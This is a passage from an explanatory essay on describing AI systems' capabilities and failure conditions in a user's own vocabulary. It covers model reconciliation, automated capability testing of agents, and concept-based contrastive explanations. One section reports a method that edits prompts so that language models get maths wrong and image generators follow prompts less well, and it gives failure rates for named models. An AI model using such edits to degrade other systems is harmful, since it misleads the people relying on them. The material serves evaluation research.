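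Crowd-OM also has a different purpose. Its weights are based on the assumption that experts know the right answer better than others do. That makes sense for disease names, but the clerk is the authority on what she means by "old", so a description written for her should follow her usage even if experts disagree.

### What carries over to a neural network

Unlike the items on the supplier's list, a neural network's activations have no names, stated parents or definitions for a reasoner to use. One OAEI track suggests how much matchers depend on names. Its items are combinations of a drug, a genetic factor and an effect on the patient, and they have links to their parts but no labels. LogMap found no matches between them until Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues added labels. Altering the links made no difference to the result. Matcha could match a single pair without labels, but ran out of memory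 on the real tasks.

The relation types are still useful because they predict how a translation will go wrong. Suppose the form reader fails on forms in pencil, and the clerk's nearest concept is the broader "handwritten form". A warning about handwritten forms would be overcautious, and she would retype ballpoint forms that it reads well. If the form reader instead fails on damaged forms and her nearest concept is the narrower "torn form", a warning about torn forms would be true but wouldn't cover burnt ones. Broader words are dangerous in a promise of success, because they can include cases where the system fails. When no equal concept exists, it seems sensible to use broader words for warnings and narrower words for promises.

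Instance-based matching transfers even better, because "forms that the system misreads" is itself a concept, and anyone who can check the output can sort forms by it. Suppose the system misreads 30 of 200 forms. The clerk calls 80 of the 200 old, including 20 of the misread ones, so "old" has a precision of 20/80, or 0.25, and a recall of 20/30, or 0.67. The archivist calls 32 faded, including 24 of the misread ones, so "faded" has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.8. "Faded" is therefore the better warning, and finding this out doesn't require looking inside the system. The same method also works on the system's internals, with a unit's activity in place of the errors. La Rosa and Gilpin's overlap score for image networks is a version of this.

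Users can check a description for consistency using only their own categories. If the system is described as reading every typed form and misreading every faded one, the archivist can object, before anyone runs a test, that some typed forms are faded.

### Explaining a plan by reconciling two models

Two parties can share all their concepts and still disagree about the facts. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) address this kind of disagreement in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Earlier planning programs explained a plan in terms of their own model of the task. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a soliloquy, because the listener's model may be quite different. In their approach, the program uses both its own model and an estimate of the user's, and suggests changes to the user's model that would make its plan the best one under that model too.

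*Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) states this formally. Write Mᴿ for the robot's model, Mᴴ for the human's, and π for the plan that is optimal in Mᴿ. An explanation is a set of changes to Mᴴ, all taken from Mᴿ, that reduces the gap

cost of π in Mᴴ − cost of the best plan in Mᴴ

When the gap reaches zero, the plan is optimal in the user's updated model.

Suppose a program schedules work at the records office. For a box of faded forms, it plans to rescan each one under a brighter lamp and then run the form reader, which takes 3 minutes per form in total. The archivist thinks the reader can handle the forms as they are, in 1 minute, so the plan appears to waste 2 minutes per form. Her model may differ from the program's in a dozen ways, including how long typing by hand takes and which scanner is free, but she needs only one correction to understand the plan, which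 is that "the reader works only if the form is not faded." With that correction, the fastest plan she can find also takes 3 minutes, so the program's plan no longer appears to waste time. The explanation is a precondition in her own words, so it also describes one of the reader's limits.

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest sufficient set of changes, but later information may undermine it. If the archivist hears about a contrast filter that would do the job in 2 minutes, the plan will look wasteful again until she learns that the filter's licence has expired. A monotonic explanation includes the expired licence from the start, so nothing else she learns from the program's model can undermine it. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) mentions both kinds in its account of the approach. There can also be several smallest sets, and *The Emerging Landscape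 of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

### When the user's model is unknown

All this requires an estimate of the user's model, which a program rarely has for somebody it has just met. In *Not all users are the same* (2021), Soni and colleagues address this by clustering data about past users into types. Their system works out a new user's type during the conversation and adapts its explanations to it. They treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the program has to infer something hidden, here the user's type, from what it observes.

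The inference can be quick. Suppose the office has equal numbers of archivists and clerks, and that an explanation using the word "faded" puzzles 10% of archivists and 70% of clerks. If a new user is puzzled, the probability that she is a clerk rises from 0.5 to

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.875

This fits well with Marti and colleagues' finding that people's concepts fall into groups. But it can only choose among the types it has learned, so a user unlike any of them will get an explanation meant for someone else.

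Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, avoid modelling the whole user. Their robot is an arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why it can't do something, a language model uses the question to estimate only the difference between her model and the robot's. It looks for the cause in this order:

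1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all?
2. Is the action in fact available now, so that there is no disagreement?
3. Has the robot located such an object in the present scene?
4. Is an unmet precondition blocking the action? If not, the robot has presumably never learned it.

If the user asks about a "greenish cup", for instance, the language model matches it to the robot's symbol for a green mug, finds none in the current scene, and tells her so. She can also correct the robot. If it refuses to use a microwave because it believes the door is closed, she can say that the door is open, and the system overwrites its belief. This helps when the robot's perception has failed, but it makes the robot's model worse when the user is mistaken.

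Besch and colleagues ran 40 test episodes three times each on a simulated copy of the robot. The system correctly explained failures to locate an object every time, and unmet preconditions 79% of the time. A model given the camera image but not the robot's own models did considerably worse. The scores are averages of ratings by one of the researchers and by the same language model that the robot used. No outside users took part, so the study shows that the explanations were mostly correct but not whether they helped anyone.

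### The shared vocabulary

The main objection to model reconciliation is that it usually assumes both sides already share a vocabulary. It worked for the archivist because she had the concept "faded". The clerk doesn't have that concept, so the program cannot add "the form is not faded" to her model as a condition she could check.

Besch and colleagues ran into this problem on a small scale in the robot study. They assume that the robot's symbols have meanings in English, but the language model sometimes interpreted "ikea_bagganas", the product name of a kitchen cabinet, as an IKEA bag. When the researchers added a dictionary of uncommon terms, accuracy on unmet preconditions rose from 79% to 92%. They could add that dictionary because somebody knew what the symbols meant, but often nobody knows what a unit in a neural network stands for.

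*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* defends the approach by pointing out that the idea of reconciliation does not depend on how the models represent the task. This is true of the definition, but an explanation must still be in a form the user can understand. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) accept in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that explanations require "a shared vocabulary between AI systems and humans", and they devote a chapter to vocabulary mismatch.

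One could align the vocabularies first and reconcile the models afterwards. This should work when the clerk has an equivalent concept, but otherwise it can fail in a way that is hard to notice. Suppose the program replaces "faded" with her nearest concept and tells her that the reader works only on forms that are not old. If the box in front of her holds old forms, the plan now looks optimal in her model, and by that test the explanation has succeeded. The explanation does not meet the formal definition, because the change did not come from the program's own model, but the program cannot detect this if it assumes its translation is correct.

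## Testing an agent and describing what it can do in the user's terms

Model reconciliation starts from a symbolic model of the AI system. Most systems do not come with one, so somebody has to infer one from the system's behaviour, and watching is often not enough. If a cleaning robot has only ever worked with the lights on, an observer cannot tell whether it needs them, but could find out by switching them off. Since 2021, researchers at Arizona State University have been building programs that plan such tests automatically and report the results in predicates that a user understands.

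### From recorded runs to candidate capabilities

The earliest of these programs, the 2021 agent interrogation algorithm, described an agent's elementary actions. The 2022 method of Verma and colleagues discovers an agent's capabilities without needing a list of them beforehand. It takes the agent, a simulator the agent can act in, and the user's predicates, each with a test for whether it holds in a given raw state. The agent must be able to accept a target state and try to reach it, but it can use any internal method.

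In the Zelda-like game, the player has to defeat the monster, pick up the key and leave through the door. Seven predicates describe the game: an object is in a certain grid cell, a cell has a wall, a cell is clear, the player is next to something (the monster, key or door), the monster is alive, the player has the key, and the player has escaped.

The program gives the agent random tasks, each with a start and a goal, and records every state the agent passes through. It then works out which of the user's predicates hold in each state. Many raw states satisfy the same predicates. For example, when the player turns on the spot, the pixels change but none of the seven predicates does, so the program treats the two states as one. The result is a much shorter run, described entirely in those predicates.

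Each step in the shortened run is a candidate capability. If s is the set of statements that hold before the step and s′ the set that hold after it, the effects are

became true: s′ \ s

became false: s \ s′

where the backslash means "without". Suppose the player is in cell 6 and the monster is next to him in cell 5. After the fight, "cell 5 is clear" has become true, while "the monster is alive", "the monster is at cell 5" and "the player is next to the monster" have become false. The step also gives some information about preconditions. The monster was alive when the fight began, so the capability cannot require a dead one.

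Finally, the program replaces specific objects with variables, so that cells 5 and 6 become "cell 2" and "cell 1" of a general pattern. It merges candidates whose conditions and effects now match, so a fight in the corner of the grid and a fight beside the door count as the same capability.

### Choosing between rival descriptions

The recorded runs are rarely enough to determine the preconditions. If the player held the key in every recorded fight, the key might be necessary for winning or irrelevant. For each capability and predicate, the precondition can require the predicate to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out. The same three options exist for the effects.

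The program found six capabilities for the game. With seven predicates, each of which can appear in the preconditions and in the effects, there are 2 × 6 × 7 = 84 places to fill. Three options for each place give 3⁸⁴, or about 10⁴⁰, possible descriptions, and that is a low count because it uses each predicate only once per place. *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Black-Box Taskable AI Systems* (Verma, 2024) describes how to avoid checking them one by one. The program settles one place at a time, and when a partial description conflicts with the agent's behaviour, it eliminates every fuller description that contains that part. Each place has three pairs of versions to compare, so on the same low count there are at most 252 comparisons.

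To decide between two versions, the program looks for a test on which they predict different results. To test whether the player needs the key to get rid of the monster, the starting situation could put the player next to a living monster without the key, and the target could be the same except that the monster is gone. The agent does not work with the user's predicates, so the program translates both situations into complete game states and lets the agent try to get from one to the other. If the agent succeeds, the key cannot be necessary, and the program discards the version that says it is. Longer tests give the agent several such states to reach in order.

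For the fight, Verma and colleagues obtained this description:

| The player can do this when | Afterwards |
|---|---|
| the player is at cell 1 | cell 2 is clear |
| the monster is at cell 2 | the monster is not at cell 2 |
| the monster is alive | the monster is not alive |
| the player is next to the monster | the player is not next to the monster |

The word "defeat" does not appear in it, and readers have to recognise for themselves what the capability is.

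Verma and colleagues tried the method on this game and three others, in which the player cooks pasta, pushes blocks into holes or builds a snowman. Some of their agents searched for a solution each time, while others followed hand-written policies (fixed rules for what to do in each state). Larger grids needed more tests. The policy agents nearly always needed more than the search agents, because they often failed to pass through the states a test prescribed.

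### What the guarantees depend on

Verma and colleagues prove that the finished description is consistent with the recorded runs, meaning that it contains a capability for every change in them. They also prove that it is as full as the evidence allows, since any further condition or effect would conflict with a run that some agent compatible with the record could produce. Finally, they prove that with unlimited random runs, the program would discover every capability that the predicates can express, with probability 1.

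The most important guarantee for a user is realizability, which means that from every raw state that fits a capability's preconditions, some sequence of actions brings about its effects. Without this guarantee, a user could read the description and believe that the player can defeat the monster when he is stuck.

All of this depends on three conditions:

1. The world is deterministic and fully observable, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and nothing relevant is out of sight.
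2. The predicates satisfy "local connectivity". If two raw states look the same in the user's predicates, the agent's actions can lead from either one to the other.
3. The user's predicates can express a correct, deterministic description of the capabilities.

The game shows how local connectivity helps. The player can hit the monster only while facing it, and none of the seven predicates records which way he is facing. The description omits this condition but is still true, because a player facing the wrong way can turn around. A missing concept does little harm if the agent can satisfy the omitted condition by itself.

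It would be different if the player's sword broke after three fights and could not be mended. Without a predicate for the sword's condition, "next to a living monster" would describe both a player who can win and one who can't. The description might then include a victory the player can't achieve. It could also include a false precondition. If the sword happened to be broken when the program tested whether the player needs the key, the agent would fail, and the program would wrongly conclude that the key is necessary and tell the user so clearly, in her own words. The clerk at the records office has the same problem if she has no concept for "faded" and the program tests the agent in terms of "old" and "new".

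Realizability is also weaker than it sounds, because it requires only that a suitable sequence of actions exists, not that the agent would find it. An agent that searches every possibility will find it, but one with a fixed policy may not. Test results are therefore needed, along with the proof, to show that the agent reliably succeeds when it tries. However, *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (2026) proves that black-box testing cannot in general certify rule-like capabilities for every case.

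### Do the descriptions help people?

Verma and colleagues recruited 108 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly split them into two groups of 54. Everyone read the rules of the game. One group then read what each of the five keys does, including that pressing a key when the player is facing another way only turns him. The other group read the six capabilities the program had found.

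Each participant also chose a short name from a list for every key or capability. Participants then answered five questions, each with pictures of a starting position and a final position, by picking the sequence of keys or capabilities that leads from the first to the second. The researchers excluded participants who failed an attention check and analysed 84 responses, 41 from the key group and 43 from the capability group.

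The capability group answered all five questions faster, and each difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05). It also gave more correct answers, though Verma and colleagues report a significance test only for the times. Its members understood the descriptions well. All 43 chose the right name for four of the six capabilities, 91% did so for going to the door, and 84% did so for picking up the key. The other 16% chose "break key" for that last capability.

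The study compared capability descriptions with an alternative that was easy to beat. In the sample question that Verma and colleagues published, the key group had to trace sequences of more than ten key presses while keeping track of the player's direction. Almost any summary in larger steps would have been quicker to use, including one a programmer had written by hand in a few minutes. The study supports describing agents by capabilities, but it provides no evidence that automatically discovered capabilities are better than a good manual.

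Everyone in the capability group also received the same vocabulary, which the researchers had compiled from common English terms, so the study did not test whether a description in a person's own concepts would have helped that person more. Participants had to give a route between two positions, whereas someone like the archivist mostly needs to know when the system will fail.

### Actions with more than one possible result

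A robot that repeats an action may get a different result, which the 2022 method cannot handle. Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, present a program called QACE that can. Its descriptions list the possible outcomes of a capability with the probability of each. One of their examples is a robot that serves in a café. It can try to pick up an item if its arm is empty, its battery has charge, and the robot and the item are at the same place. The outcomes are:

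- with probability 0.7, the robot ends up holding the item
- with probability 0.2, the battery runs out and the item stays where it was
- with probability 0.1, nothing changes

QACE first learns which outcomes are possible and leaves the probabilities for later. Each test is a policy, such as "if there is an item on the table and your arm is empty, pick it up; if you are holding an item, take it to the dishwasher". One run might not show every outcome, so the agent carries out each policy several times (five in the experiments). QACE then estimates the probabilities by counting:

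P(outcome) = runs of the capability with that outcome / all runs of the capability

With more runs, these estimates approach the true values, provided the vocabulary is complete and there is at least one situation in which all the outcomes can be told apart. If some predicates are missing, the theory still guarantees that everything in the description is correct, but the description may be incomplete.

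An omission can matter a good deal. Suppose a café manager's vocabulary has nothing about batteries. A flat battery looks the same to her as no change, so her description of the robot includes a 0.3 probability that nothing happens. When nothing happens, she will reasonably tell the robot to try again. But in two out of three of those cases (0.2/0.3), the battery is flat and the robot will fail however often she repeats the command.

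Verma and colleagues tested QACE on five simulated agents, including the café robot, a driving agent and a lift controller. QACE learned from a single small problem with at most seven objects, and they then checked its descriptions on larger ones. The learned probabilities were almost identical to the true ones for all five agents. On the four agents that also worked with an existing method, GLIB, QACE matched the best accuracy of GLIB's more successful version with at most 4% as many samples. GLIB did slightly better only on a warehouse robot with two capabilities, one of which always had the same result.

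QACE has to be given the names of the capabilities, unlike the 2022 method. *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity* (Verma, Karia and colleagues, 2023) then presented a method that both discovers capabilities and handles uncertain outcomes. Another program in the series deals with agents that have changed since their last assessment. Verma explains that it uses the old description and a few new observations to choose its tests, so it doesn't have to assess the whole agent again. This is useful for systems that are updated often, as long as somebody notices when an update has changed what a system can do.

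### Agents built on language models

Earlier tests of these programs mostly used planning systems and hand-written policies. In *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (2025), Bramblett, Karia and colleagues apply the approach to agents that run on language models or have learned by trial and error. Their program, PCML, identifies each capability by the result the agent is instructed to bring about (its "intent") and records everything else that happens along the way.

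The descriptions can also contain "or". In one example, a robot's intent is to clean a room, and the condition is that it has the vacuum cleaner and is either charged or at its charger. It then cleans the room and runs out of charge with probability 0.5, cleans the room and ends up at the charger with probability 0.25, and runs out of charge without cleaning the room with probability 0.25. The chance of a clean room is therefore 0.75. The chance of a flat battery is also 0.75, which the owner might want to know before giving the command.

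PCML chooses its tests by comparing two descriptions of the same agent. It groups the tested states by their observed outcomes. The pessimistic description applies each group's rule only to its tested states, while the optimistic one also extends every rule to all the untested states. Any description that fits the data lies between these two. PCML therefore searches for a policy whose results would differ greatly between them, has the agent carry it out 25 times, and updates both descriptions.

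If the two descriptions come to agree and every possible outcome has occurred at least once, they match the agent's true behaviour, again provided the predicates can express it. In practice, PCML stops when its time runs out or when 20 tests in a row add nothing new. It reports the pessimistic description, which contains no predictions for untested situations. That seems right for a statement of limits, though it leaves the user to guess what the agent can do in those situations.

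One of the agents used the language model GPT-4.1-mini to move around a 7 × 7 grid with two locked doors, a key and several patches of lava. The vocabulary described its position only by quadrant. When told to go to the north-west quadrant, the agent got there 10% of the time, and it picked up a key and opened a door that it did not need. It fetched the blue key from the south-west quadrant 80% of the time when it started in the north-west but failed when it started close to the key, which is the opposite of what most people would have expected.

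The other language-model agent controlled a robot arm over a table with blocks and a cup, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to choose each movement. It put the green block on the yellow one only about 6% of the time, and it picked up a whole tower in 40% of cases. Part of the problem was visual, as it often mistook the yellow block for the green one when the two were close together. Both language models are small and old, so these figures are weak evidence about current agents, but they show that the method can find limits nobody would think to ask about.

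To measure accuracy, Bramblett and colleagues compared the probabilities in each learned description with how often the outcomes occurred in fresh runs. In the grid, the average error was about 60% lower with PCML's planned tests than with random ones, and the result was similar for an agent in a cooking game. For the robot arm, the error was only about 20% lower, because the arm behaved so erratically that planned tests were not much more informative than random ones.

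Before taking these measurements, they removed the rules under which an agent failed to achieve its intent, along with any capability it never achieved. This makes sense for studying what agents can do, but it means the error figures don't cover situations in which a system always fails, which are the ones a warning has to describe.

Bramblett and colleagues also tried replacing particular objects and places with variables, as the 2022 method does, but the descriptions were inaccurate. The grid agent could fetch the key from some quadrants but not from others that were connected in the same way. Each description therefore applies only to the objects and places in the tests. Knowing how this agent behaves in one room may not help a user in the next, whereas in the game a description of one monster applied to all of them.

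### Missing concepts that look like chance

In a probabilistic description, a gap in the user's vocabulary can look like unreliability in the agent, as it may in METR's mixed results on tasks of similar length. Suppose the form reader reads every crisp form and no faded one, and the clerk tests it on a box of 100 old forms, 40 of them faded. If her vocabulary has no term for "faded", her best description is that it reads old forms with probability 0.6. That is accurate for this box, but if 90 of the 100 forms in the next box are faded, the reader will get only 10 right.

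The 80% figure for the blue key could have a similar explanation. A quadrant contains several cells, and the agent may always succeed from some and always fail from others. A user cannot tell from the number alone whether the agent is erratic or her concepts are too coarse. Repeating a test from the same raw state would help distinguish these cases. If the result never varies, the apparent randomness must come from the vocabulary. PCML already repeats each test 25 times from one raw state, so it has suitable data for at least the first step of each test. A large difference in results between raw states that share a description would suggest that the user needs another concept, but not which one.

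### Readable rules from edited prompts

The methods so far need a simulator and a list of predicates. For a language model that answers questions, changing the question is often easier. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes one concept in a prompt at a time and learns general rules about which changes affect the result.

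The method starts with a goal, a set of prompts, and an "autorater", a program that checks whether an output meets the goal. A language model lists the concepts in each prompt and suggests edits that add, remove or replace one of them. Because an edit changes a concept rather than a single word, replacing "man" with "woman" in "a man and his son" also changes "his" to "her". The target model then responds to the edited prompt, and the autorater records whether the edit worked. In one task, the goal was to make mathematics problems harder for a model to solve correctly. The autorater used algebra software to work out the right answers, and an edit worked if the model got the answer wrong.

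A language model uses these records to write a list of good and bad strategies, which Kalibhat and colleagues call a constitution. (Other researchers use that word for a set of principles that a model should follow.) To check a draft, Kalibhat and colleagues give a language model the draft and some of the edits, and have the model predict which edits worked. They use the wrong predictions to revise the draft, and keep the version that leads to the best predictions on a separate set of examples.

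This procedure comes close to measuring understandability, except that a language model makes the predictions. Kalibhat and colleagues did not test whether people could make them too.

The table gives their results for mathematics. The first two columns of figures show how often the predictions were right with the first draft and with the final constitution. The last two show how often up to four edits made the model fail, without and with a constitution.

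| Target model | Predictions, first draft | Predictions, final | Failures without constitution | Failures with constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69% | 76% | 13% | 62% |
| o4-mini | 55% | 69% | 10% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 67% | 23% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 78% | 17% | 47% |

The constitutions were very good for finding failures, raising the success rate of the edits by an average of 186% across all 14 combinations of model and task. They were less good for predicting whether a particular edit would work. The final constitutions were 67 to 78% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing, since the examples contained about as many successes as failures. A user with one particular problem needs that prediction, whereas an engineer trying to break a model needs only a few strategies that usually work.

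Some of the rules differ by model. Adding irrelevant variables to a simple problem could make GPT-5 fail, but it had little effect on o4-mini or the two Gemini models. Adding exponents caused trouble for the models in general. These models date from 2025, and their successors may not have the same weaknesses. For image generators, the goal was to make the picture match the prompt less well. Removing a relation or the object of a verb worked on OpenAI's GPT-Image, while Google's Imagen 4 was more sensitive to details that clashed with the setting.

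Kalibhat and colleagues also included a task with a known answer, in which they tried to make a model keep to a word limit. The autorater accepted responses of fewer than 50 words, but the program that suggested edits never received that number. The constitutions still included sensible strategies, such as requesting a single unit of text or changing the tone. This is some evidence that the method finds real regularities and doesn't just produce plausible advice.

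They acknowledge that the method depends entirely on the autorater. This matters little for mathematics, where software can calculate the answer. For images, the autorater was itself an AI model, so a rule about when pictures fail to match their prompts might partly describe the autorater's own mistakes. They also learned the rules from single edits but then applied up to four in a row, and some combinations may behave differently from the individual edits.

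The rules are in plain English, but not in every user's vocabulary. One of the strategies for GPT-Image is "Removing a Critical Relational Element." A linguist may see which words this refers to, but someone who wants a picture for a birthday card probably won't. Kalibhat and colleagues let a language model choose both the edits and the rules, but it should be possible to limit them to concepts from a particular user's list.

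## Explaining a single failure and noticing that a word is missing

People often want to know why a system didn't do what they would have done, and don't need a description of everything it can do. Researchers call this a contrastive question, of the form "Why P and not Q?", where Q is the alternative the user has in mind. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020; final version 2022) presents a method for answering such questions in concepts that the user supplies.

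The system answers either that the user's plan would fail, because an action lacks a precondition, or that it would work but cost more than the system's own plan. If the user's plan is just as good, the system can switch to it. Sreedharan and colleagues regard the method as a special case of model reconciliation in which the user's model starts out empty, so the system doesn't have to guess what she already believes. It does need a model of the task in which it can try out actions, such as a simulator. The model doesn't have to be readable by people, because the method uses only its predictions.

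### From a failed action to a missing condition

The main example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player starts on the highest platform and has to reach a key. The system's plan is to climb down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and go to the key, at a total cost of 20. A user asks why the player doesn't walk left instead of jumping. The system can work out that this would fail, but it represents the situation as 256 bytes of game memory, which would mean nothing to her.

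The system therefore has to learn to recognise her concepts. For each one, it trains a classifier (a small program that sorts cases into classes) on examples of situations where the concept holds and where it does not. In the Montezuma's Revenge experiments, the researchers acted as the user. They chose ten concepts for each screen and used scripts to collect about 600 positive examples for most of them, and twice as many negative ones. The classifiers were 99.7% accurate on average. The researchers also added the opposite of every concept, such as "no skull on the left", which made 20 per screen.

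The system then finds the first action in the user's plan that fails and lists every concept that is absent at that moment. Any of these could be the missing precondition. To narrow the list down, the system makes random moves from situations in the two plans and looks for nearby situations in which the failed action works. An action can't require something it has just worked without, so the system strikes out every listed concept that is absent from one of these situations. If H is the list and C(s) is the set of concepts present in situation s, then each time the action works in s,

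H becomes H ∩ C(s)

Suppose the system finds two situations in which walking left works. The table shows an invented run with four concepts on the list.

| Absent when walking left failed | Just past the skull | On the top platform | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| no skull on the left | present | present | survives |
| skull on the right | present | absent | struck out |
| holding the key | absent | absent | struck out |
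| on a ladder | absent | absent | struck out |

The system reports the surviving concept as the cause, so the user learns that walking left failed because there was a skull on the left. If several concepts survive, it reports only one, because social science research suggests that people prefer selective explanations. This suits a question about one failure, but a user who deals with the reported condition may run into another that the system didn't mention. The explanation also applies only near the two plans, because the system took all its samples there.

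Sreedharan and colleagues tried this on four failing alternatives, three on one screen and one on another, and the search found the right condition each time.

The cost version answers a user who suggests attacking the skull, a move that the researchers added to the game. The system tells her that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500. This figure is the action's lowest cost among the sampled situations in which the concept holds. The system finds such a minimum for each step of her plan, starting with one concept per step and adding more if necessary, until the minimums total more than 20, the cost of its own plan. With too few samples, the system can overstate a minimum because it may have missed the low-cost cases.

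### When no concept survives

If the user's list had no concept for a skull on the left, the two situations in the table would have ruled out every concept on it. As long as the classifiers are right, this would show that nothing on the list explains the failure and that the user needs another concept.

Many methods can't produce this result because they always return the best match. The menu of errors in the records office does this, as did the labelling method that called a shop-window unit "trade name, brand name". The method described here can reject even the best available concept.

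The clerk might describe forms only as old or new, typed or handwritten, and torn or whole. If the reader fails on an old, handwritten, whole form, the candidates for the property it needs are "new", "typed" and "torn". A single old, handwritten, whole form that it reads correctly eliminates all three. The clerk then knows that her words can't distinguish the two forms, which is much better than believing that the reader needs new forms. The system can also ask her for another concept, for instance by showing her pairs of situations and asking what differs, as Sreedharan and colleagues suggest in their book.

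The signal can fail to appear when it should. If the search in the table had stopped after the first situation, and "no skull on the left" had not been on the list, "skull on the right" would have remained. The system would have told the user that the player can walk left only when there is a skull on his right. A classifier that wrongly detected a skull to the player's right on the top platform would have had the same effect.

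Classifiers also caused false alarms in the experiments. Some of the less accurate ones missed a concept that was present, so the search removed the true precondition and emptied the list. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore switched to a version that lowers a concept's probability when the concept seems to be absent, and removes it only when the probability falls below 0.01. This makes false alarms rarer, but it can also keep a wrong concept on the list longer.

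More samples don't help if two concepts always occur together. Suppose every faded form in the clerk's box is old and every crisp one is new. "New" will then survive as a precondition however many forms the system tries from that box, and nothing will suggest that "faded" is missing. Only a form from another box could reveal the mistake. The method can also combine the user's concepts into compounds such as "new or typed". These let it express more conditions, but each is another candidate that could survive by accident.

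The list contained the right concept in all the reported experiments, so they don't measure how often the method detects that a concept is missing.

### Other signs of an incomplete list

The elimination method needs an action that clearly works or fails. For neural networks that classify things, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a completeness score, which measures how much of a network's accuracy a set of concepts can recover:

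completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

If the network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50%, and the best predictor that sees only the concepts is right 70%, the score is 0.5. A low score suggests the network relies on something outside the list.

The score can fall abruptly when a concept is missing. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that takes several yes-or-no features, each true half the time, and checks whether an odd number of them are true. With a concept for every feature, the score is 1. If one concept is missing, predictions from the others are no better than guessing, and the score drops to 0. A user with words for all but one of the features could therefore be unable to predict the model's output.

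*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for concepts extracted automatically from a network. There is an upper limit on how far the concepts fall short of reproducing the network's outputs, and it depends on how accurately they can reconstruct the network's activations.

Another sign of a missing concept is that the known ones seem to contradict each other. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by her distances to the North and South Poles. She expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But if she dives into the ocean, both shrink, because she has moved towards the centre of a round Earth. Without a concept of depth, she sees this as a contradiction.

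To detect such cases, Parisini and colleagues compare the directions in a network's activations for known concepts with directions that a program found without labels. Two known concepts are "frustrated" if, for example, they oppose each other but an unlabelled direction is aligned with both. The comparison gives more weight to differences that affect the network's prediction. In 50 simulations of a round Earth and 50 of a flat Earth, this weighted measure distinguished the two (p = 0.005), while ordinary geometric similarity did not (p = 0.12).

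The measure can also overlook a missing concept that is important but unrelated to the ones the user has. The task in the simulations was to say whether a treasure was within a certain distance, and depth matters for that on a flat Earth too. But depth doesn't affect the distances to the poles there, so it causes no frustration.

### How confident the system should be

A user who supplies the concepts also limits the possible explanations. If the clerk is convinced that age is the problem, most of her list may be about age, and an explanation drawn from it will probably support her view. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built this way could easily reinforce a user's confirmation bias. They therefore attach a probability to each explanation and propose that the system give only explanations whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

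For preconditions, the probability depends on how surprising it is to find the concept present whenever the action works. Let q be the current probability that the concept is a precondition, and f the share of all nearby situations in which it holds. If the classifier is perfect and the concept is present in another situation where the action works, the new probability is

q / (q + f × (1 − q))

Suppose q starts at 0.5. If the concept holds in 20% of situations, one such observation raises q to 0.83. If it holds in 99.9% of them, raising q to 0.9 takes about 2,200 observations, because a concept that is nearly always present will usually be there when the action works, whether or not the action needs it.

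This happened in Montezuma's Revenge. The player is rarely right beside the skull, so "no skull on the left" is nearly always true. The conditions behind the other two failures on that screen were also common. In the least certain case, confidence in the correct explanation was only 0.511, even though the search had eliminated every other candidate after about 100 samples. The paper's appendix gives an average of 0.504 for the three failures on that screen and 0.86 for the one on the other screen.

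The only remaining explanation gets a confidence of just 51% because the score allows for a cause that the user has no concept for. If the list were certain to contain the answer, that explanation would have to be right. With this scoring, a threshold of 0.9 would have withheld all four correct explanations in Montezuma's Revenge. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold according to how much harm a wrong explanation would do, including the loss of the user's trust.

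The score also depends on the simplifying assumption that a concept which is not a precondition appears as often in situations where the action works as elsewhere. The researchers checked this on the puzzle game Sokoban, and the two frequencies never differed by more than 0.018. The experiments also treated all concepts as independent, although many that people supplied for Sokoban were correlated or even described the same thing. In the clerk's box, where "new" and "crisp" always go together, the score for "new" would rise with every form the system read correctly.

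### Where the concepts came from, and whether they helped

In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target. Sreedharan and colleagues made one version with a switch that the player should turn on before pushing, and another with pink cells from which pushing carries a heavier penalty. Graduate students unfamiliar with the research played the games and then described the concepts they thought mattered. Six students supplied 25 different concepts for the switch version, and seven supplied 38 for the other.

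The researchers dropped two descriptions from each list because they couldn't make sense of them. Of the others, they kept the 18 and 32 that came up often enough in play. They wrote scripts to find examples of each remaining description instead of asking the students to sort situations, so the classifiers learned the researchers' interpretation, which may not be quite what the description's author meant.

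They then ran two studies with other graduate students. In the first, participants saw a plan, a failed or higher-cost alternative, and two explanations of what was wrong with the alternative. One explanation used concepts, while the other only pointed out the failed action or listed the exact cost of each step. For failures, 19 of 20 participants found the concept explanation more useful. For costs, the main results give 16 of 20, but the appendix gives 14, which would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Participants rated the explanations they chose as only moderately complete, with averages of 3.5 out of 5 for failures and 3.2 for costs.

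In the second study, participants played the switch version themselves. If they tried to push the box with the switch off, the game restarted and they saw an explanation. One group read which precondition was missing. The other saw a saliency map, a picture that highlights the areas an AI player would focus on most. The highlighted area always included the switch.

| | Missing precondition | Saliency map |
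|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 25 |
| Average time to finish | 44 seconds | 134 seconds |
| Average number of steps | 36 | 53 |

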